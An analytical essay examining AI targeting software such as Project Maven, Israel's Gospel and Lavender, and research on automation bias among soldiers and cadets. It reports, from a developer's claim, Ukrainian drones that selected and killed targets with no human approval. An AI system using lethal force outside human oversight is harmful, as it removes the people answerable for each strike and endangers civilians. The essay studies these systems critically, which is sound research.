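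The two groups also did different kinds of targeting. The corps mainly directs artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning air attacks significantly more complex, because staff have to coordinate aircraft and crews up to 72 hours ahead. Stutz (2003) reported from the centre, in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, that the urgent-targets team had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike and look for ways to reduce it. The team also had to work with the centre's other planners before anyone approved an attack, according to the US Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon practised some of these checks, but on targets with nobody living nearby.

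The figure of 20 also leaves out some of the people whose work the cell depended on. At least 21 companies helped to build the software. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments, and another contractor ran continuous tests. The 2003 centre had outside help too, so a fair comparison would count contractors for both. Without that count, it is hard to tell how much of the work disappeared and how much moved to contractors.

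The corps was a formal partner in the study and supplied data for it. It had good reason to pick a flattering comparison, but the result may still be correct.

Other claims about Maven give very different ratios. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led its development at the corps, has cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with one-tenth of the manpower, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claims a far larger reduction. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, he says that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That is 650 to 1,300 times less labour.

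Drew Cukor said his colleagues spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together, which allows a rough check on these figures. If software did all of the gathering and none of the analysis, the same analysis would need 3 per cent of the people, about a 33-fold saving. A hundredfold or thousandfold saving would mean that software had also taken over much of the analysis, or that people had stopped doing it. Cukor was speaking loosely, but O'Callaghan's tenfold figure is easier to believe than the others. It also covers a whole operation, though outsiders can't examine the study behind it.

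### Targets per hour

The published rates are just as hard to compare, partly because some are per hour and others per day.

| Rate | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Probasco, on Army leaders' hopes in 2024 | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as a goal |
| 1,000 an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, March 2026 | Recommendations that Maven can generate |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Katrina Manson, May 2026 | Targets processed before and after the addition of language models |
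| 10 a day, then 300, with 3,000 as the aspiration | A European general, in The Economist | Targets at his own command |

Whitworth was the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports his statement, and GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's. Between 2024 and 2026, the figure of 1,000 an hour changed from the number of decisions Army leaders hoped soldiers would make to the number of recommendations an official said software could produce. People are still needed to decide on those recommendations, even though software can produce them unattended.

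Twenty people working for an hour have 1,200 minutes between them. If they make 1,000 decisions in that time and do nothing else, they have 72 seconds of one person's time for each, which is less than the hurried reviewers had in the earlier illustrative example. If two people must review each target, each person has 36 seconds.

Manson's daily figures match a claim in her book. CSIS quotes an unnamed official from the book who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with another fivefold. Rudaw puts the rate before AI at just under 100 targets a day, which those multipliers would raise to roughly 1,000 and then 5,000. All these figures may come from the same few people, which could explain why they agree.

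No armed force attacks anything like 1,000 targets an hour. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. At 1,000 an hour, Maven could have recommended that many in 13 hours. Past a certain point, the supply of aircraft, munitions and approvals limits how many targets a force can attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply.

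A commander with far more nominations than weapons could tell his staff to take longer over each nomination and discard the doubtful ones without losing any attacks. But Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. If she is right, a shortage of good targets can't be the reason for that speed.

### Sixty per cent and eighty-four per cent

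The only widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg that the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The software was trained largely on images of deserts and did worse in other terrain.

These percentages don't separate missed tanks from rocks that the software mistook for tanks, a difference that matters greatly to people in nearby houses. They also don't show how long the analysts had or whether they worked from the same images.

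Suppose the figures are the share of real tanks found, and a day's imagery contains 100 tanks. Analysts who look at every image find 84, and the software finds 60. If analysts check only the objects the software has marked, and the marking doesn't help them recognise tanks, they confirm 50. The combination that needs the least labour therefore finds fewer tanks than either analysts or software alone. If both search everything and their misses are unrelated, they find 94 between them, but this saves no labour.

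That calculation assumes there are enough analysts to look at every image, and there never were. If they have time for only a fifth of the images, they find 17 tanks, while the software finds 60. So a force short of analysts can gain a great deal from software that is less accurate than they are, but a force that has enough analysts loses accuracy if it cuts their numbers because it has the software.

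Maven has almost certainly improved since. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" its performance is dramatically better, but gives no new percentages. Commanders told The Economist that the software's target lists are generally reliable, and one officer said that it tends to be better than a harried analyst at recognising civilian objects. These people know the system well, but most of them have a stake in it. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war with Iran. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2026 estimate of 25 per cent for "error propagation" in AI-assisted targeting, but without a definition it can't be compared with the older figures.

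Users can partly compensate for weak software if they know when it is failing. Probasco found that soldiers in the exercises noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, and that some switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. They could do this because they had time to watch the results and engineers to ask. The software's own warnings are a poor substitute for this monitoring because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, image classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong answers.

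Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) noted that the Air Force's compilation of 2003 figures also did not assess the accuracy of any bombs. The 20 soldiers are said to have matched the "performance" of the 2003 operation, but there is no public accuracy figure for either.

### What people and software cost

The Pentagon requested roughly $180 billion for military personnel for fiscal year 2025, with about 1.28 million troops on active duty. Some of that money goes to reservists and to retirees' health care. Excluding those amounts, an active-duty service member still costs well over $100,000 a year, before training, equipment and most medical care. The calculations below use $120,000 as a round number.

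Air Force officials said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone on patrol around the clock took about 168 people, and a Reaper about 180. These totals include pilots, sensor operators, mechanics and the dozens of people who process and analyse what the aircraft collects. At $120,000 a year each, 180 people cost $21.6 million annually. If 60 of them were analysts and software could do half their work, the Air Force could save $3.6 million a year on each patrol, or use the same analysts to cover a second patrol.

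Maven's cost is harder to establish because most published figures are contract ceilings, which limit what the Pentagon may order but don't show what it has spent. Palantir's Maven contract began at $480 million in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. A Tom's Hardware article doesn't support its own headline, which puts the investment at $13 billion. The article mentions a separate $10 billion Army agreement that combined 75 existing Palantir contracts, many of which presumably have nothing to do with targeting.

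According to CSIS, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, for fiscal year 2027. The March 2026 memo on making Maven a formal budget programme (a "programme of record") set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Harper's article, published eight days before the deadline, still described the change as an order. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

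If all $2.3 billion went to Maven, it would cost $23,000 for each of 100,000 users. The same money would pay for about 19,000 service members. To pay for itself through saved wages alone, Maven would have to replace about one person for every five users, which seems unlikely.

If the 20-against-2,000 comparison is taken literally, however, saving 1,980 people would be worth about $240 million a year, and the savings from ten such headquarters would cover the whole request. The United States has eleven combatant commands, but they are not all fighting a war on the scale of 2003. The air operations centre nearly tripled in size for the invasion, probably by borrowing most of the extra staff from other units. An army that needs fewer people for such a surge can leave the rest in their usual jobs, which is a real benefit but does not reduce the payroll.

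Some savings come from replacing other software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief now counts "six, eight, ten" systems that Maven has replaced, each with its own licences and maintenance contracts. The Pentagon may also want speed enough to buy Maven even if it costs more than it saves. That is the natural reading, since the military talks constantly about speed and seldom about payroll, and it makes cost a weaker explanation for Maven than the staffing figure suggests.

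### Did anyone lose a post?

There is no public evidence that the Army or any other service has abolished targeting posts because Maven made them unnecessary. The limited evidence available suggests that commanders have mostly used the time saved to process more targets.

Much of what the software does was not previously anyone's job. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, more than any government would have hired. Using software to review those images makes no one redundant and creates work for the people who check its labels.

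The Army leaders whom Probasco describes wanted to make more decisions per hour, not to cut the payroll, and the European general hopes to get from 300 targets a day to 3,000. But human review can suffer even if no posts are cut. Some insiders acknowledged to The Economist that the growing scale and tempo of strikes have created incentives to give computers more latitude to fire on the targets they generate.

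Staffs may still shrink. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to save labour in nearly every stage of planning air attacks, from gathering information to scheduling aircraft and writing orders. They think the people it frees could concentrate on oversight. These projections rely on an analogy with the 18th Airborne Corps, so they have the same weaknesses as the original comparison. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list pressure to cut people and time further as a risk. A leader who sees the software finish the quick parts of a job in seconds may underestimate how many people the slow parts need, and a headquarters that has cut its staff will struggle if the software fails.

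Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" in its production or distribution. Producing intelligence is different from approving an attack, but this change would remove analysts from the work before approval, and the commander who receives the intelligence may have nobody to ask how it was produced.

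The clearest sign of institutional self-interest in this history concerns budgets rather than jobs. Project Maven began as a tool for intelligence analysts. When its leaders turned it towards artillery, they moved the money too, at the expense of the intelligence agencies' plans. Probasco reports friction between the two communities and thinks some of it was probably financial. Analysts who objected were defending their budget, but they may also have been right that unwatched video was the more urgent problem. There were doubters on the artillery side too, including a soldier who at first said bluntly that the software didn't work.

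Finding out what happened to the labour Maven saved would require the number of authorised posts in each targeting specialty before and after it arrived, the number filled, the number of contractors working alongside them, and the number of nominations they handled each day. If posts fell while nominations stayed level, the services used the saving to cut costs, and if posts stayed level while nominations rose, they used it to handle more nominations. Vacancies matter because abolishing posts that a service couldn't fill saves nothing. The Pentagon must hold most of these figures, and few of them would be useful to an enemy.

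### Countries short of people, or short of trust in them

The United States can usually find more analysts if it pays for them, but some other countries can't. Those countries provide a rough test of whether a shortage of analysts leads an armed force to remove human approval or only human labour.

Ukraine is the most pressing case. It has fought a much larger country since 2022, has struggled to replace its losses, and in 2024 lowered the minimum mobilisation age from 27 to 25. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* recounts a claim, reported in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. According to their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard software. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The claim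 comes from someone with a product to promote, and it is unclear whether Russian jamming broke the link or the Ukrainians cut it themselves.

Jamming explains this at least as well as the manpower shortage does. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and even an army with plenty of operators would want software that takes over when the link fails. Such software saves very little labour, because a person still launches the drone, flies it most of the way and often chooses the target.

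Fibre-optic drones help show whether armies want autonomy more to resist jamming or to save on pilots. These drones trail a thin cable back to the operator, so jamming can't affect them, but each one still needs a pilot. Ukraine and Russia both use them in large numbers, which they would have little reason to do if their main aim were to save pilots. This suggests that keeping the link has so far mattered more than cutting wages or headcount. However, cables limit range and can snag, so an army might also want autonomous drones to avoid those problems.

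A case of one soldier sending out ten drones that choose their own targets, in a place where the radio link works well, would be stronger evidence for the manpower explanation. The June report describes ten drones but no working link, and it gives no figure for how many people launched and supported them.

South Korea and Japan are short of troops but not at war, so jamming can't explain their choices about automation. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, and its defence ministry reported in 2025 that the armed forces had shrunk by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000. It has added cameras, sensors and AI to the surveillance of its border with North Korea. When it tested armed sentry robots there in 2010, officials said that a person would have to approve any shot. Keeping watch is dull work that takes many people, so automating it saves far more staff than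 removing the person who approves the shot, which saves almost none.

Japan has followed much the same course. Its Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted in fiscal year 2023. The navy's newer Mogami-class frigates have a crew of about 90, less than half that of many older destroyers. In its first AI policy, issued in 2024, the defence ministry gave the shortage of personnel as a reason to adopt AI and listed target detection among the uses. That year Japan also told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Japan's law and politics would make such weapons difficult in any case, so this restraint may have little to do with staffing, but it does show that a country can be very short of sailors and still keep people in charge of firing.

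China, by contrast, has plenty of potential recruits, but its leaders have long doubted the quality of its officers. For about a decade its military press has repeated a slogan about "five incapables", according to which some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Leaders who believe this have a reason to want software that advises or even corrects commanders, however little those commanders cost.

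The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, and political commissars share authority with commanders to protect that control. A weapon that picks its own targets could escape the Party's supervision as easily as a disloyal officer could. Decision-support software is less threatening because it could let senior leaders see what a commander knew and whether he followed its recommendation. A CSET review described by Tom's Hardware found such systems in Chinese military procurement requests. The requests don't show how much freedom a commander would have to reject the software's advice.

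If the Party's concern with control prevails, a Chinese headquarters might keep all of its officers but give them less discretion. Its staffing figures would then show no change, although the officers would have lost much of their power to refuse.

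## What surveys and experiments with soldiers show

Researchers can study how people respond to wrong answers from software by giving them a task, offering advice and recording who takes it. Staffing figures don't show this, and few researchers have run such experiments with soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran one with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers, and they report it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

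### Friend or enemy

Cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the clues partly or completely hidden. A "team member" then offered an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer or keep it.

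The researchers randomly chose either a human analyst or an AI algorithm as the team member, and described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Half of the versions gave the right answer and half gave the wrong one. In some rounds the cadets got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

The comparison group was 702 civilians in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. They differed more from the cadets in other ways. Women made up 57 per cent of the civilians but 28 per cent of the cadets, and the civilians answered in the year ChatGPT appeared, when most people knew less about AI. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent volunteered and completed the survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course.

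Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. Officers who anticipate a very fast war might rely too heavily on a machine that offers speed. But cadets study military technology and expect to depend on it in combat, so they have good reason to learn when it fails.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians by either of the paper's two sets of rates. The text gives 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for civilians (56 per cent as often), while the summary tables give 0.14 and 0.23 (61 per cent). Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tables seem to give the share of advised rounds in which people switched, since the earlier study reports the same 0.23 for all its respondents. The rates in the text are about half as large, so they may count only some of the switches.

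Cadets switched at a higher rate when the adviser had been extensively tested (0.085, by the measure in the text) than when it hadn't (0.046). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (0.065 against 0.061). Civilians responded very little to either the adviser's testing or whether it was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving weight to a system's testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because the researchers made the "extensively tested" adviser wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had no way to find this out. Reviewers in an armed force who rely on test records likewise depend on the tests being conducted and reported honestly.

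### How often the cadets followed bad advice

The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where a careful person could check the answer against a printed guide. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
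| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The model's estimates are higher than the raw shares because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. This makes them more relevant to targeting, where it matters how many wrong nominations a reviewer will let through. They are also imprecise, because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

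The practice scores complicate the comparison. There were only two possible answers, so 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help from an adviser described as well tested, so some of the civilians' "bias" may have been a reasonable response to a task they couldn't do. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets still did better. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the effect of skill.

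The cadets' skill also gave them more chances to switch to a wrong answer, since only people whose first answer is right can do so. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets who started out right switched to follow wrong AI advice about 11 per cent of the time, and civilians about 35 per cent. By this measure, the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published figures.

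The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful because they seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44 per cent would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost every time they got it. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, they had a wrong answer to correct in only 23 per cent of the rounds in which the AI was right. Real rejections could then make up at most about 12 per cent of all rounds.

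Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But if the measure also counts people who agreed with the AI from the start, the conclusion doesn't follow. The experiment therefore gives a usable rate of automation bias for cadets but no usable rate of algorithm aversion. Judging whether reviewers are worth having requires both rates, as the example of the twenty reviewers showed.

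### Was it the training?

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment, in which nobody was trained. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching is a likely cause of the cadets' better results but say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Fourteen per cent of them answered both of the survey's quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28 per cent of the 9,000 people in the earlier study.

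Yet when the researchers modelled who followed wrong advice, being at West Point made a detectable difference, but neither a person's background in AI nor their trust in it did. The academy selects able and disciplined students, who may simply have tried harder. Cadets may also be more used to studying aircraft shapes. To test whether the training made the difference, researchers would need to give an AI course to some cadets and delay it for others, then compare them on the same task. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

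The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than civilians were, but also more worried about its dangers. The share of cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial uses exceeded the share who disagreed by 87.7 percentage points, compared with 72.5 points among civilians. (Defense One reports these net figures as the shares who agreed.) Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among civilians those who agreed led by 27 points.

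### A little knowledge

The civilians came from a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. Psychologists call the overconfidence of beginners the Dunning-Kruger effect.

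The results have roughly that shape. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent as background increased, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. For familiarity alone, meaning how much someone had heard or read about AI, the probability rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22.

These figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance rather than over-reliance. The evidence for a decline among experts is also weak. The model's published coefficients give 16 per cent at a background score of about 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who know nothing.

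It is also unclear where the cadets fall on this curve. In the model, the curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the index. By that estimate, they should have been among the most reliant people in either study, but they switched much less than the civilians. In the simple averages, the peak is nearer 0.2, which would place the cadets well past it, as Kahn and colleagues assume.

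Even so, the rising part of the curve is a reason to be cautious about short courses. A brief introduction is the cheapest way to train Maven's many new users, but if Horowitz and Kahn are right, it could lead them to rely on the software more than before.

Skill at the task had the opposite effect. People who got none of the practice rounds right later switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. This agrees with Hawley's conclusion from the Patriot crews that a human check depends on the operator's own ability. If an armed force lets its analysts lose that ability because the software does most of the identifying, it should expect them to defer to the software more.

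### What officers say they trust

Other researchers have asked officers for their opinions instead of giving them a task. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, describes the respondents as a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers.

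Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate many randomly assembled descriptions so that the researcher can work out how much each feature matters. The officers imagined the Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful enemy. Each of nine scenarios varied nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

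Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust in AI, which was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Trust was 0.11 higher at the highest level of precision than at the lowest, 0.09 higher with international regulation than without it, and 0.09 lower for a fully autonomous system than for one that shared control with people. Officers also trusted AI somewhat more for gathering intelligence than for strikes.

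The wish to protect human jobs does not seem to explain the officers' distrust of full autonomy. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with people, and officers who mainly wanted to protect posts should have preferred the manual version. Civilians with no military career to defend dislike full autonomy too. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

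Lushenko presents the survey as a study of strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenarios describe a technology used on the battlefield, so we may learn more from the answers about weapons and targeting than about advice to presidents. He acknowledges that other researchers could add scenarios explicitly about strategic choices.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow had earlier studied officers in training, in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They questioned the common assumption that young officers will readily trust AI because they grew up with computers. They were particularly interested in "minotaur" warfare, in which AI directs human soldiers, rather than "centaur" warfare, in which humans direct machines. Discussing the findings with Sparrow and Henschke in the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust,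 Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that cadets can learn to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they trust AI used for strategic decisions. Sparrow adds that familiarity may make people less critical of a technology than they should be.

In the same conversation, Lushenko says senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors insist that AI is necessary to stay ahead of an adversary. This is his interpretation, and the officers' survey did not measure it. If he is right, surveys of trust are a poor guide to staffing, since an officer could privately distrust a system and still recommend it to a superior who wants to hear that it works.

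### Rank, specialty and career stake

Rank had only a limited effect on the officers' answers, but most of them were senior officers with decades of service, so the sample varied too little to show much about rank. A survey that included sergeants, captains and colonels from the same headquarters would be a better test, because the people who check target nominations every day are often well below the rank of a war college student.

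Lushenko doesn't compare pilots with analysts or lawyers. The West Point cadets had no specialty yet, and Kahn and colleagues don't report which branch they hoped to join. So neither study can show whether people whose jobs depend on reviewing target nominations trust targeting software less than people whose jobs depend on buying it.

There is weak evidence that officers have an interest in avoiding blame. Those who favoured congressional approval for the use of AI trusted AI more, by 0.14, but this result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Lushenko suggests that political approval may shield commanders when something goes wrong, and that international oversight could spread responsibility for civilian deaths. Both ideas are plausible, but officers might equally want oversight because they think it prevents mistakes.

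One officer wrote that he or she would want precision above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". This officer seems to regard a human operator as a partial substitute for accuracy. That attitude is consistent with Elish's account, though one comment can't show how common it is. The survey did not ask officers how much time or power the accountable person should have.

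The political scientists Macdonald and Schneider studied troops on the ground who call in air support. According to Lushenko, they found that these soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. The soldiers don't fly aircraft, so they weren't defending their own jobs. Pilots overhead might respond better to a confused battle, or the soldiers might only believe they do. Either way, people can strongly prefer to keep a person in the cockpit even when they gain nothing from it professionally. Researchers who find the same preference among pilots therefore need a comparison group like this one before they attribute it to self-interest.

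PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research with pilots on the "pull-down effect", in which one faulty machine lowers people's trust in the others. The sample was small, and Lyons, one of the researchers, warned against relying on the study alone. But unlike the aircraft task, it tested people who may one day work with drone swarms.

### What the aircraft task left out

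The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, with no quota, no backlog and no commander waiting for an answer. Their mistakes harmed no one's career and killed no one. They took seven or ten seconds per aircraft, which is similar to the shortest approval times reported from Gaza, but a reviewer there might face the same kind of decision all day.

The adviser was also unrealistically bad, since it was wrong half the time. Useful targeting software would be right much more often, which could make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who resists a poor adviser for ten rounds might well approve a wrong nomination after a month of using software that errs once in a hundred nominations.

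The experiment measured only what happens when software gives bad advice. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gives no warning. If software doesn't mark a building as a school, a reviewer may never think to check.

Armed forces can also decide for their reviewers how far to rely on a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer controls the aircraft better during the launch, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. The Navy had good technical grounds for this rule, but a headquarters could issue a similar one for targeting software without such grounds, perhaps to process more target nominations with the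 same staff.

Discussing their own results, Kahn and colleagues argue that if soldiers follow standing procedures in trusting an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, not a biased operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) likewise treats reducing the bias as a job for organisations, through their training, design and procedures. An experiment on individual cadets can't detect organisational pressure, because the cadets were free to answer as they liked.

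### An experiment on the incentives themselves

None of these studies varied cost, career prospects or blame, so they cannot show how much institutional incentives affect review. An experiment could show this by giving similar reviewers the same target nominations and randomly varying what they stand to gain or lose.

The participants should be serving imagery analysts, targeting officers and military lawyers. Each would review 200 target nominations, 20 of them wrong, over a four-hour shift. The nominations would come from exercises or old cases in which investigators have established the truth. Reviewers would have the evidence they normally use, and refusing a nomination would stop the simulated attack.

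To test the effect of career interests, the service could tell some reviewers that their results will help decide how many posts their specialty keeps, and tell others that the results will only guide training. To test the effect of blame, it could require some reviewers to explain any wrongful approval to a board, others to explain any target they missed, and a control group to explain nothing. It could also give some reviewers an hourly quota and let others set their own pace.

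Suppose reviewers with nothing at stake catch 12 of the 20 wrong nominations and reject 9 of the 180 correct ones. If reviewers whose jobs are at stake also catch 12 but reject 27 correct ones, they object more without preventing more errors. If they catch 16 and still reject only 9, the threat to their careers has made them better reviewers. Both results are possible, and only the first would support the suspicion that specialists obstruct good software to protect their jobs.

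The experiment would need more people than one headquarters can usually spare. If reviewers approved 8 per cent of wrong nominations without a quota, close to the cadets' rate, and 12 per cent with one, each group would have to judge about 880 wrong nominations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If each reviewer judged 20 of them, each group would need 44 reviewers, and perhaps twice as many because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

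Cost affects managers more directly than reviewers, so testing its effect requires a separate experiment with the officers who plan staffing. Each officer would get a budget, the software's error rate and an expected number of target nominations, then decide how many reviewers to employ. The researchers would randomly vary whether the unit keeps any savings and whether wrongful attacks count against its record. The software and workload would be the same in every version, so if officers cut reviewers only when their unit keeps the money, or add them only when wrongful attacks count against it, the incentive is affecting their choice.

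The career test is the hardest to run honestly, because researchers must either deceive soldiers about a threat to their posts or have the service let an experiment influence its staffing. A service that is already introducing the software could avoid this problem by guaranteeing review posts for three years in randomly chosen units and making no promise in the others. Researchers could then give both groups the same test cases and compare how often they reject correct nominations. Guaranteed posts might also make reviewers less careful, so researchers would need to count the wrong nominations each group approves.

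## Israel: fewer language specialists, more engineers

In the decade before October 2023, Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), reportedly gave engineers a growing share of its posts, cut Arabic specialists, and built software to do part of the specialists' work. Nearly everything the public knows about this comes from unnamed officers, some of whom may have lost influence in the change, so the number of sources for each claim matters.

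### The human bottleneck

Israeli intelligence had long kept a "target bank", a list of Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, with locations precise to the floor of a building. According to a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to approve each entry. The air force still ran out of targets in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021, as Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explained in Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*.

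Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a sabbatical in Washington in 2019 and published it in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." He argued that people were a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, no matter how many staff an army assigned. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) describes the remedy as connecting the "intelligence factory", which turns data into targets, with the "fire factory", which attacks them. Software would learn what known militants have in common and look for the same features in everyone else, but a person would still decide whether to attack.

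This argument has little to do with money. If no number of analysts is enough, an army could adopt the software and still keep every analyst. But Sariel also forecast that such technology could, within five years, replace 80 per cent of analysts who specialise in foreign languages. In February 2021 he took command of Unit 8200, which employed many such analysts.

Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who appointed him, later said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 730-fold increase. Other figures for the machine's first war, eleven days in May 2021, are lower. A Unit 8200 commander said data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets, about 41 a day, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites press reports of about 200. The figures may measure different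 things, but Kohavi was also promoting a programme he had championed.

The bottleneck tightens as an army seeks more targets. In earlier wars, officers spent a long time confirming the identities of a few dozen senior militants. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). This raised the number of possible targets from dozens to tens of thousands, more than the existing staff could have checked in the old way at the speed commanders wanted.

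### What the Gospel and Lavender produce

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) searches a shared database of intercepted communications, satellite images and other intelligence for places to target. It gives analysts the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and buildings that it links to militants. One former military leader told the Post that its image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to check each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

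Lavender identifies people as potential targets. According to +972's sources, it rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the rating, as does changing phones or addresses often. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home.

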